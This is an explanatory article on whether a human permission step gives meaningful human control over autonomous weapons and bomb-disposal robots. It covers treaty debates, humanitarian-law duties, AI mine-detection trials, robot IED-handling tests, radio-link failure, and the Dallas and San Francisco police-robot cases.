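# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and bomb-disposal robots: does a human permission step count?

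## What are a permission step and meaningful human control?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Much of the discussion has been about "meaningful human control", the demand that humans keep substantive, not just formal, control over the use of force. There is still no agreement on what such control requires.

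A permission step is a point at which a machine must stop until a human approves the action it proposes. Armed systems can have one, and so can disposal robots, which people use to find, inspect, move or neutralise explosive ordnance. People often call such machines safe because they have this step, but whether it justifies that claim depends on what the approval involves.

A News reported that when the treaty's Seventh Review Conference closed in November 2026, states had agreed to two more years of work but had not settled whether new rules would be legally binding. Days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons* (2026), had urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

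### Four arrangements, and the loop

Teleoperation is the direct remote control of a robot's movements, like steering a toy car with a handset. In a permission step, the machine prepares an action and waits for a human to approve it, as a banking app does when it fills in a transfer and waits for the customer's thumbprint. With a veto, the machine goes ahead unless a human stops it. For example, a laptop may restart in sixty seconds unless its owner clicks "cancel". Advance authorisation is approval beforehand for a class of actions within set limits. A customer who signs a direct debit agrees once that a company may collect its bills, and gets no request when each payment falls due.

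A permission step differs from a veto in what happens when the human does nothing. A bank transfer that needs approval stays in the account, but a laptop set to restart unless the user cancels will restart. Likewise, if an operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off by a broken radio link, a machine that needs permission doesn't act, while one subject only to a veto does.

Military and campaign documents mostly use different terms, which describe the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, gives a widely used version. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human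 input or interaction.

| Arrangement | If the human does nothing | Nearest loop term | Weapon example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | No attack follows | In the loop | Remotely piloted armed drone |
| Permission step | The machine waits | In the loop | Aircraft that reports a possible target and awaits authorisation |
| Veto | The attack goes ahead | On the loop | Missile defence that fires under human supervision |
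| Advance authorisation | The attack goes ahead within the limits set | Out of the loop, roughly | Shell that searches a chosen area for vehicles |

The term "in the loop" is imprecise because it covers two quite different jobs. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, quotes official descriptions of both. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that all use of weapons from its Reaper drones depended on commands from the flight crew. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 described a possible unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a type of target and report what it found to a supervisor, after which a human might authorise an attack. The Reaper crew directs the weapon, while the supervisor in the doctrine note starts from something the aircraft has already picked out and may know little about what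 it passed over.

A human can be "out of the loop" at the moment of attack and still have set limits on what the weapon does. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, describes sensor-fuzed weapons such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell. A commander positions a search area and fires. The weapon's sensors then search that area for objects that match a stored profile, for instance the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. Nobody approves that strike, and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could fit the profile. The commander did choose the place and time, so this is advance authorisation. How much the commander can foresee depends on the size of the area and the length of the search. Article 36 also observed that nobody envisages even a fully autonomous weapon operating without some human-set parameters.

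Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon with a human "on the loop" as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively absent. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the group asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would satisfy the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The same review gives the American equivalents of the loop terms. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages targets, or types of target, that a human operator has selected, while "autonomous" covers weapons both with and without a human supervisor. Readers of American and campaign documents therefore have to check which sense of the terms each document uses.

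### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition rests on three functions. Identifying means classifying an object as fitting the description of a target, selecting means settling on that object for attack, and engaging means applying force to it. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which negotiates text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by consensus, used all three verbs in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025). Delegates had argued over whether to include "identify", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. A weapon can still meet the definition when a human has fixed the general class of targets. The chair confirmed that reading at the closing session of September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

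The definition doesn't depend on whether the weapon flies or has a pilot aboard. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) pointed out that the drones then in the headlines had relatively little automation, and that a person controlled any use of weapons. A drone is an autonomous weapon only if it can find, choose and strike a target itself once launched.

The use of artificial intelligence also does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous. If image-recognition software marks vehicles in a video feed, and a human studies the feed, picks one vehicle and fires, the weapon is not autonomous. A shell that compares heat readings with a stored profile is autonomous because it performs all three functions, though it needs no AI in the current sense. As A News notes, AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, which matters for human control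 whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates autonomy in a weapon's mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and detonates by itself, but its targeting is not autonomous. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but its trigger is not autonomous. A permission step relies on this second arrangement, in which the machine finds the target and a human releases the force. Bomb-disposal robots have traditionally been less autonomous. In 2014, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), grouped them with other military systems at the less autonomous end of the spectrum.

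### The law the human has to apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict, and three of its duties recur throughout the debate.

- Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack that is expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
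- Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if circumstances change.

A sensor reading is not enough to fulfil these duties. Correctly identifying an object as a tank doesn't establish who is standing beside it or what destroying it would gain. Article 36 argued that nobody can state in advance when an attack would be disproportionate, because the proportionality rule calls for a moral judgement. So an approver who knows only that an object matches a profile has part, perhaps a small part, of what the law requires.

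Lawyers widely agree that the legal duties fall on people, but they disagree about how early people can discharge them. In a background paper on the key elements of human control, Article 36 (2016) argued that a machine never applies law but runs a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, and that a human must make a fresh legal judgement for each attack. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, accepts that the obligations bind human attackers but argues that attackers can in some circumstances meet them by relying on an autonomous weapon. On this view, a well-founded decision before launch may be enough.

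### How the phrase entered the debate

Campaigners and military lawyers already disagreed about autonomous weapons when the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared. In November 2012, *Losing Humanity* had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied in *Out of the loop* (2013) that supporters of a ban underestimated how far existing law would control the weapons. The British government also opposed a ban, but on 26 March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control".

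Article 36, which had called for a ban a year earlier, compared that promise with the 2011 doctrine note in an April 2013 paper. The note described an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human, as "only a small technical step" beyond the case of the supervisor. It added that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could be shown to have assessed the legal principles properly. If the government stood by both statements, it was unclear what it meant by "human control". Thomas Nash, the organisation's director, said in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that unless Britain explained its promise, "we are at risk of sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons".

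The paper asked Britain to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks and to spell out what that meant. It also asked for a firmer commitment against developing weapons that could attack without such control, and for recognition that a treaty was necessary. It then listed minimum requirements under three headings:

- *Information.* The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why the system has suggested a particular object, of the mission's aims, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
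- *Action.* Starting the attack should take a positive act by a human operator.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

A permission step satisfies the second heading on this list because it requires a positive act by a person. On a strict reading, a veto over each attack does not, since silence is not a positive act. Neither arrangement guarantees adequate information or accountability, and a designer could add an "approve" button to a weapon without changing either.

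The wording spread quickly. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that humans should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched that year and that the parties to the CCW agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts. Delegations from 87 countries attended in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, meaningful human control became one of the main themes there, and Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Croatia strongly backed a rule that humans must control each attack. Later academic writing sometimes gets the term's origin wrong. The introduction to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI*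 (2025) credits two philosophers at Delft, but they published their theory in 2018, and the chapter later credits Article 36 with the term.

Much of the phrase's appeal was that people could support it before agreeing on what it meant. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) observed that it gave governments a common language whatever their technical knowledge, and did not require them to predict how the technology would develop. As long as nobody fixed its meaning, supporters of a ban could read it as excluding fully autonomous weapons altogether, while others could hold that reliable design and predictable behaviour gave enough control without a human decision on each target.

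People who disagreed about whether to prohibit the weapons could still agree that a token human operator was no safeguard. *Losing Humanity* quotes Thurnher, then a US Army lawyer and an advocate of autonomous weapons, as writing that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

### What each word was meant to exclude

"Human" means that software cannot take over the legal judgement. A programmer can instruct a machine to look for certain heat patterns, but Article 36 argues that the person who plans or decides on the attack must still assess the target in the circumstances of the time.

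"Control" excludes a person who watches or receives reports but cannot change the result. UNIDIR thought the word more precise than talk of a loop and less passive than "judgment". American officials have preferred "judgment" because they say "control" can suggest constant human input. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's warning that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment if "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes. Article 36 had argued for its own wording with almost the same example, in which a person presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

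Article 36 (2015) told British MPs that meaningful control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction, and Article 36 (2014) asked diplomats for control that was "meaningful not formulaic". The organisation presented the adjective as a marker for a threshold that states still had to define, and it conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have left the same question open. Critics are right that "meaningful" is vague, but these alternatives are no more precise. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because the word suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

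The original phrase had a fourth part, "over individual attacks", which many later users dropped. Without it, UNIDIR noted, a reader cannot tell whether the control is supposed to cover the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. The words rule out a single approval for a whole campaign. One attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but Article 36 insisted that it be limited in space and time, because a commander who approves too much at once can no longer assess the risk to particular civilians.

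In an invented case, a bomb-disposal robot stops on a road, marks an object on its operator's screen and proposes an action with two buttons, "approve" and "refuse". The robot cannot continue without an answer, so the operator is in the loop. The operator may have a clear view of the object and time to study it, or only a coloured box on a poor picture and a queue of vehicles waiting. The permission step is the same in both situations, so it doesn't settle whether the operator controls the outcome or what else that control requires.

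## What does a bomb-disposal robot do itself, and what does its operator decide?

Disposal work has seven stages: search, detection, identification, approach, physical handling, neutralisation, and confirmation that the area is safe. A designer could require an operator's permission at any of them, so what the operator approves depends on the stage. Early on, the operator may only be approving a drone flight over another field, but later they may be approving the movement of a live device.

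In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) wrote that military disposal robots mainly did reconnaissance and delivered explosives for detonation, and that a technician usually teleoperated them. They expected more autonomy to shorten each task and perhaps let one technician run several vehicles.

Supervised autonomy falls between teleoperation and full autonomy. The robot carries out tasks itself while a human sets goals, monitors and can intervene. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, separates entry-level tasks, which follow simple rules and have results a robot can measure, from specialist tasks. Bomb disposal involves both. For example, a robot can measure whether its gripper has closed on a bag, but a specialist has to judge whether to move the bag.

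| Stage | Robot under teleoperation | What developers have automated | Decision left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Carries cameras and other sensors | Turning drone images into maps | Where to look, and with which sensors |
| Detection | Sends back pictures | Marking possible explosives in images | Which marks to follow up |
| Identification | Gives a closer view | Suggesting a type of object | What the object is and what threat it poses |
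| Approach | Drives where the technician steers | Planning steps, opening doors | Whether to go, and by which route |
| Handling | Moves its arm as the technician directs | Reaching and grasping, mostly in laboratories | Whether to touch the object at all |
| Neutralisation | Brings the tool or charge to the device | Little in published trials | Whether, when and under which plan |
| Confirmation | Takes another look | Supplying images as evidence | Whether the search was thorough enough |

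### Search and detection

Automation has gone furthest in the first two stages, and Ukraine has been the main place for testing it. *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, by Kyaw Lin Htut, describes the method of Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a demining organisation with nearly 400 operational staff there. Its survey teams interview local people and look for visible evidence without entering suspect ground. Drones photograph the area, and staff used to check the images frame by frame. Since December 2023 NPA has also uploaded images to commercial services whose software marks possible mines and other ordnance. A person then labels each mark as confirmed, suspect or removed. By October 2025 NPA had run more than a million images through SpotlightAI, one of these services.

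This review takes place well away from the hazard, usually without much hurry. In a United Nations demonstration north of Kyiv in June 2023, a company that makes such software had 72 hours to return its results for a 25-hectare field, according to one of its founders in IEEE Spectrum's *Ukraine Is Riddled With Land Mines. Drones and AI Can Help*. A reviewer with that much time can study an image carefully, compare it with others and ask a colleague.

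A reviewer who checks only the software's marks can catch false alarms but won't find a mine the software failed to mark. The HALO Trust, another demining organisation, therefore has trained staff check its model for misses as well as false alarms, according to ReliefWeb. Misses matter more because when an NPA team finds no evidence of explosives at a site, the site goes forward for removal from Ukraine's national database.

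The United Nations Development Programme tested seven organisations' drone systems in central Ukraine in May 2024 (Crowther and Shepel, 2024, *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*). The organisers laid 27 real munitions, free of explosive, in a 1.44-hectare imitation minefield and six more in a larger plot. The two best teams each found more than 55% of the targets across both plots. In the imitation minefield, a team with cameras and a magnetometer, which senses metal, found 71% of metal objects and 67% of buried ones. A team with only cameras found 78% of surface objects and 62% of plastic ones. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines.

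Those rates may overstate how well the systems work. The organisers could lay the items only the day before testing began, so freshly disturbed earth probably revealed some of them. Other debris on the range distorted the false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless objects a clearance team would have to investigate for each real one. Crowther and Shepel concluded that human experts still had to do the final review of the data.

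A laboratory comparison from July 2026 gives clearer error rates, though for only two types of mine. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026, *SULAND_v2*) trained 35 versions of image-detection software on photographs of realistic replica mines lying on the ground in Italy, and tested them on other photographs from Italy and on photographs from the United States. The table gives two versions, the one with the best overall score in each country.

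| Detector | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US | Alarms that were correct, Italy | Alarms that were correct, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

On American ground, YOLOv12-Small missed three out of five mines, and more than half of its alarms were false. RF-DETR-Large did much better but still missed about a third of the mines, and it processes only 22 images a second, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small. All 35 versions were less accurate there than on familiar terrain, so an operator who has seen the software perform well in one region can't assume it will do as well in another.

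People make mistakes with these images too. When Lekhak and colleagues audited the original dataset, they found mines that the first labellers had missed and labels where no mine was visible. Better labels raised the measured accuracy of one family of detectors by 15 to 20 percentage points on Italian test images.

It is harder to establish how much work the software saves. According to Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025), an 18-month NPA study found that SpotlightAI raised productivity by more than 800% and survey speed by 300%. NPA's own paper makes far more cautious claims. Nobody had recorded staff hours between November 2023 and February 2025, so Kyaw Lin Htut could not tell whether the software had saved any. The paper then compared two survey teams, one with the software and one without, over about six weeks in August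 and September 2025. Each team spent about 325 person-hours and mapped two confirmed hazardous areas, so there was no gain in speed. The areas mapped with the software were about twice as large in total, at 39,072 square metres against 18,655.

The paper makes no claim about what caused that difference, and the software may not be the cause. The teams surveyed different villages, which may have had different amounts of hazardous land to map. The team with the software also spent twice as many person-hours flying drones. Both teams spent almost the same time on images, 46 person-hours with the software and 44.5 without. If more flying meant more pictures, the software may have made each picture quicker to review, but two teams are too few to tell.

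The British Army has tried a similar division of labour. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, an April 2026 announcement from the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, reports that Army operators used AI tools to locate and identify dozens of replica mines and munitions from drone data. Dstl also said it could rapidly retrain the models for new threats and terrain. That would address the weakness found with the Italian and American photographs, but Dstl published no detection or false-alarm rates with the claim.

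### Identification

A mark on an image shows a team where to look, but someone still has to decide what the object is and whether it is safe to send anything towards it. The image may not show enough to decide this. Scientific American reported that the detection system of one research group, the Demining Research Community, could find explosives on the surface but not those deep in the ground or under vegetation. Software can also find a mine but name the wrong type, as some detectors in the Italian and American test did.

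Identifying an improvised explosive device (IED) also means asking who placed it and when. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) publishes guidance on the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), which set the rules for humanitarian clearance. Its *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* requires a clearance organisation to suspend all operations if it suspects that someone placed a device after the survey or after clearance began. Work may resume only when the organisation has established that it is not a deliberate target, or when it has enough security. A picture may show the device's shape and position, but the organisation has to learn when and why it was placed from earlier surveys, local people or the security forces.

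### Approach and handling: the Valkyrie trials

The most detailed public account of a disposal robot that stops for human approval is *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues, 2019), which reports a test of whether a two-legged robot could do a bomb technician's job. Small tracked robots can fit between parked cars but struggle to open a car door, and the larger ones that can open the door are too big to fit between the cars. Valkyrie had an hour to cross broken ground, pass through a gap about half a metre wide, open a car door, take out a bag with a suspected IED inside and, without dropping it, shut it in a containment vessel.

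The operator sat behind a curtain with no direct view of the robot. The screen showed a camera picture and a three-dimensional map that the robot built from its laser scans. To make the robot walk, the operator placed a marker at the destination and waited 10 to 40 seconds while the software planned each footstep. The planned steps then appeared on the map, and the operator started the walk if the steps looked right. Before the robot moved its arm, a transparent arm on the screen previewed the motion. While the robot was opening the car door, its program also paused and prompted the operator to confirm that it was safe to continue.

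Once the team could finish within the hour, it made 33 timed runs and completed 19 of them. The robot fell in ten runs and got stuck in four. Successful runs took about 37 minutes on average. In the best full run, which took just under 27 minutes, the robot stood still for 13 minutes and 14 seconds. The researchers saw this as a reason to improve the interface and add more autonomy. But the pauses included waiting for the planner, confirming its plans, turning the camera view and positioning markers, so their total length doesn't measure how long human approval took. The operator also spent some of that time checking the plan.

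In these trials the operator checked the robot's plan before approving it, but much of what went wrong came from errors in the information behind the plan, which a preview can miss. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted as it walked, by as much as ten centimetres on difficult ground. In one run the stored map had drifted so far that the planned footsteps landed above the real ground. An operator looking at that plan would have seen footsteps placed neatly on a surface, because the plan and the map shared the same error. Incorrect readings from the force sensors in the feet led to six of the ten falls, and a preview could not have revealed those errors either.

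### What developers have shown since

British trials moved closer to field conditions. ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* reported in February 2025 that robot dogs and other machines detected and defused bomb threats over four days of tests. *MOD successfully trials robot dogs for bomb disposal*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), reported that a robot dog opened doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected IEDs and fired disruptors, which are tools for making a device safe. The word "autonomously" applied to opening doors, which is very different from deciding when to fire.

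Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine's humanitarian demining exercise* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a drone used AI to build a three-dimensional model of a destroyed building and mark the explosives in it. A ground robot with an arm then cleared its way in and removed them. Only unmanned machines entered the building, but people may still have made the decisions. The article doesn't specify how much of the ground robot's work a person steered.

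Laboratory work outside bomb disposal suggests how the handling stage may develop. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that an operator guides by hand gestures and then lets finish the last part of a reach on its own. Two raised fingers select autonomous mode, and a closed fist starts the robot moving to the object and grasping it. The operator can take over again at any time, and does so for delicate work such as turning a valve. The operator decides when the robot may act alone, rather than answering a request from it. Because the operator has been working with the object before the handover, they are less likely to see it for the first time in a prompt.

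Sharing the work can also improve results. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared teleoperation, shared control and automatic operation on construction tasks for a two-armed robot. Teleoperation rarely succeeded, because coordinating two arms from a distance is hard. Under shared control, the human interpreted the target and guided the rough movements while the robot made the precise ones, and this succeeded more often and faster. Fully automatic operation did best, but under conditions the researchers had defined and calibrated in advance. A robot handling an improvised bomb cannot rely on such conditions, so the shared-control result is more relevant to bomb disposal.

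### Neutralisation, and who may authorise it

Under the first IMAS principle for IED disposal, as GICHD sets it out, operators should use robots or other remote or semi-remote means rather than neutralise devices manually. Any action that physically changes a device could set it off. Approval for such an action may therefore be impossible to take back, which is seldom true of approval to fly another search pattern.

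The standards also divide staff into levels, each with defined responsibilities and competencies, according to *IMAS Levels of EOD & IEDD Qualifications* (2023). For IED work, GICHD describes Level 1 staff as searchers who find and recognise devices. Level 2 staff manage search teams or help a disposal operator prepare equipment, and Level 3 and 3+ staff carry out disposal. In conventional ordnance disposal, Level 3+ is for specialists trained in particular hazards, according to GICHD's *New version of International Mine Action Standards 09.30 on Explosive Ordnance Disposal* (2015). In February 2022, the standards' review board approved a full revision of the conventional competencies and amendments to those for improvised devices (Evans and Perkins, 2022).

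A qualified operator may still need someone else's approval. For certain types of device, IMAS requires a written plan and approval at the appropriate level before disposal. National authorities and clearance organisations decide which devices need a plan and who signs it. In GICHD's example, a radio-controlled device needs its own plan, while a pressure-plate device may count as a standard case. An organisation can also require a Level 3+ operator to oversee Level 3 operators.

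If the device needs a written plan, an operator who presses "approve" on the robot's control screen can carry out a decision that a supervisor has already made, but can't replace that decision. If the robot proposes something outside the plan, even a qualified operator may exceed their authority by approving it. The permission step can prevent this only if the software holds the approved plan or the operator remembers its limits.

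The IMAS rules cover humanitarian work. Where fighters are using IEDs in a conflict, the security forces are responsible for disposal and have their own rules. In Canada, for example, the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 8000-0, Explosive Ordnance Disposal* authorises the department and the armed forces to use explosives for disposal inside the country, provided they follow a second directive on how to conduct it. This authority belongs to the organisation and its people, regardless of which machine they use.

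Someone also has to judge whether the search was thorough enough to confirm that the land is safe for people to use again. Survey and clearance aim to make "all reasonable effort", a phrase NPA takes from the mine action standards. For the phrase, NPA refers to GICHD's *Technical Note 07.11/03* (2021), which is advisory and has no legal force. A drone can supply new images for the file, but an image that shows no mines can't rule out buried plastic ones, which every team in the 2024 trial struggled to find.

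### When the radio link fails

A permission step needs a connection between the robot and the person who approves, and that connection is least dependable where much of the work is done. Parts of Ukraine have poor connectivity because of damaged infrastructure and heavy jamming of GPS and communications, according to NV's *UK researcher develops drone system to detect plastic landmines*, so a practical detection system there has to work without the internet. Detection software can do that by processing images on the spot, but this doesn't replace the connection a robot needs if a person must approve its movements first.

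If the link to the operator drops, the robot waits. This may be harmless on an empty stretch of road, but if the robot stops beside a device, the operator can't see the device and the robot blocks the way to it. If the robot is already holding the device, even standing still may be dangerous.

The Valkyrie trials had a similar problem without any radio failure. In four runs, the robot's balance software paused a walk and would not resume it. Jorgensen and colleagues considered the pause useful after a collision but a hindrance when the robot had hit nothing. In the second case they thought overriding it was usually safe, but an operator can do that only while the link works.

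Designers can prepare for a lost link by giving the robot instructions in advance. For example, the operator might allow it to retrace its route after a set time without contact. The operator gives this advance authorisation without knowing where the robot will be when the link fails. Retreat makes sense for a robot that has touched nothing, but it could be wrong for one with a device in its gripper. A cable avoids jamming, but it limits the robot's range and can snag.

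If the robot stays stuck, the team can wait, send another robot or send a person. Sending a person puts someone next to the device, which the robot was meant to prevent. So the rule "the robot does nothing without permission" is safe only if somebody has planned what to do when permission can't reach the robot.

### A robot on a road

In the invented case, the robot stops on a road that vehicles need to use, and the object lies near the road's edge. The operator's screen shows the marked image and a confidence score from the detection software. The robot requests approval to approach the object and move it off the road.

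The operator can see the side of the object facing the camera, its rough size and position, and whatever else is in the picture, but not what is inside it, underneath it or below the surface of the road. The software may have missed a second device nearby, and there may be people just outside the frame. The screen doesn't show when the object appeared or who left it.

The score measures how strongly the software associates the object with a type of explosive in its training images. It is easy to misread because it doesn't measure the chance that the object will explode or whether moving it is safe. It may also be unreliable on a road unlike those in the training images. Researchers are trying to make software report how uncertain its predictions are. Lekhak and colleagues describe their earlier method for flagging unreliable predictions, which they had tested only on simulated and controlled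 images.

People can die whether the operator approves or refuses. Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection* points out that, in detection, false alarms slow the work and a single missed device can kill. The operator's decision adds other risks. If the operator approves, the robot may set off a device while people are within range, or the team may remove a harmless object, miss the real device and open the road. If the operator refuses, the object stays where it is and the road stays shut. An ambulance may be stuck in the queue, drivers may try to get round on unsearched ground, or a technician may have to go forward on foot.

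## When does a disposal robot become a weapon?

The law doesn't normally treat a robot that carries a bomb away from a car as a weapon, mainly because the robot uses no force against anyone. Some of its tools are destructive. A disruptor breaks a device apart, and a robot may bring an explosive charge to destroy a mine where it lies. The operator uses both to stop a hazard from hurting people, but the same arm could place the same charge beside a person.

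Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules of IHL, refers to a "weapon, means or method of warfare" but doesn't define the phrase. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, McClelland (2003), who reviewed land equipment for the British Army at the time, took "weapon" to imply an offensive capability that a force can apply to a military object or an enemy combatant. A disposal robot has no such capability, but McClelland thought a mine clearance vehicle still counted as a "means or method of warfare" because it adds directly to a force's ability to attack. By that reasoning, the same clearance robot would count when it opens a path for an assault but not when it clears farmland for a charity after a war.

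### Design, capability and use

Governments use different tests to define a weapon. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) collected several definitions. Belgium's covers things "designed to put out of combat persons and/or materiel". Norway's covers means of warfare "particularly suited for use in combat", which is closer to a test of capability. Australia's covers an instrument of combat "used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten". An American working group proposed a definition based on the intended effect of injuring people or damaging property. Read literally, this last definition could include a disruptor, since it destroys property.

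A design test classifies a robot by its maker's purpose. L3Harris' *T4™ Robotic System* advertises a robot for explosive disposal, detecting chemical and other hazards, and clearing dangerous materials, so the T4 is not a weapon by design. A capability test would count it as a weapon, because a robot that can carry and release an object can deliver a bomb, but the same test would also cover delivery carts and many other harmless machines. A test based on use avoids this problem, but it may not identify a weapon until someone has attacked with it.

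| What one disposal robot does | By design | By capability | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a suspect bag | Not a weapon | Potential weapon, as it could carry a charge | Not a weapon |
| Carries a charge to a gunman | Not a weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Lays anti-vehicle mines | Not a weapon, unless someone rebuilt it for the job | Weapon, or part of one | Means of placing a weapon |
| Drives with a machine gun attached | Weapon, because the refit gave it a new purpose | Weapon | Weapon once someone fires it or threatens with it |

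The choice of test can affect which weapons a treaty bans. The Mine Ban Convention, as reproduced by the National Academies, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Some states and campaigners hold that the ban also covers any other mine a person can set off, including sensitive anti-vehicle mines. Other states judge a mine by what its designer intended.

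A disposal robot that becomes a weapon is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because autonomy is a separate test of what the robot can do. If a person steers the robot and fires its gun, it is a teleoperated weapon.

The target determines what an operator approves. Suppose a robot carries an explosive charge and proposes to place it beside a target marked on the operator's screen. Pressing "approve" authorises disposal if the target is a mine, but starts an attack if it is an enemy soldier lying in a ditch. For an attack, the operator has to consider distinction, proportionality and precaution.

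### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers during a protest in downtown Dallas. Officers cornered him in a college building, and the police command staff agreed to send in a remote-controlled robot with explosives strapped to it, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*. The robot detonated a pound of C4 near Johnson and killed him. KFYO reported that no American police department had done this before, and that the police chief, David Brown, said he decided on it because negotiations had failed.

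The robot was used as a weapon but not designed as one. Snopes (2016) pointed out that such robots were not autonomous and usually did only bomb disposal. But some had carried guns before. Police forces had Remotec robots with guns for setting off bombs in a controlled way, and the US military had put machine guns on disposal robots, saying they were for shooting suspected explosive devices. A robot with such a gun can shoot a person, whatever the official reason for fitting it.

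People controlled the robot throughout, so the case doesn't raise the problem of a machine choosing its own target. The question is whether the police were entitled to kill Johnson at that point. In war, international humanitarian law lets soldiers attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, without first trying to arrest him. Police must follow human rights law, which allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. If officers can safely contain a gunman and wait, they may have no right to kill him, even if he has already killed others. Sending a robot keeps officers out of his line of fire, which weakens any claim that they had to kill him to save themselves, though he may still be a danger to other people.

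Some rules on weapons are stricter in war than in policing. Lawand and colleagues list a customary rule against using riot-control agents as a method of warfare, although police forces use tear gas on crowds. A robot that releases tear gas could therefore be lawful in a police operation but unlawful on a battlefield.

In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the Dallas officers. That settled the criminal case, but it left the public with little means of judging whether the robot had been a last resort. The evidence that remained secret included transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). Those transcripts would help show whether talking had failed.

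San Francisco considered the question before any such killing took place there. *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (Symon, 2022) explains that a California law, AB 481, had required police forces to list their "military" equipment and its uses. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for an equipment policy that let police use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police chief, William Scott, called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

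A week of protests followed. On 6 December the supervisors voted unanimously to ban such use "for now" and sent the issue back to a committee, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). The first vote made killing one of the robots' expected uses and the second removed it, but neither changed the robots' design or capability.

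### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use ground robots extensively to lay mines as well as to clear them, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). The robots also carry supplies and evacuate the wounded.

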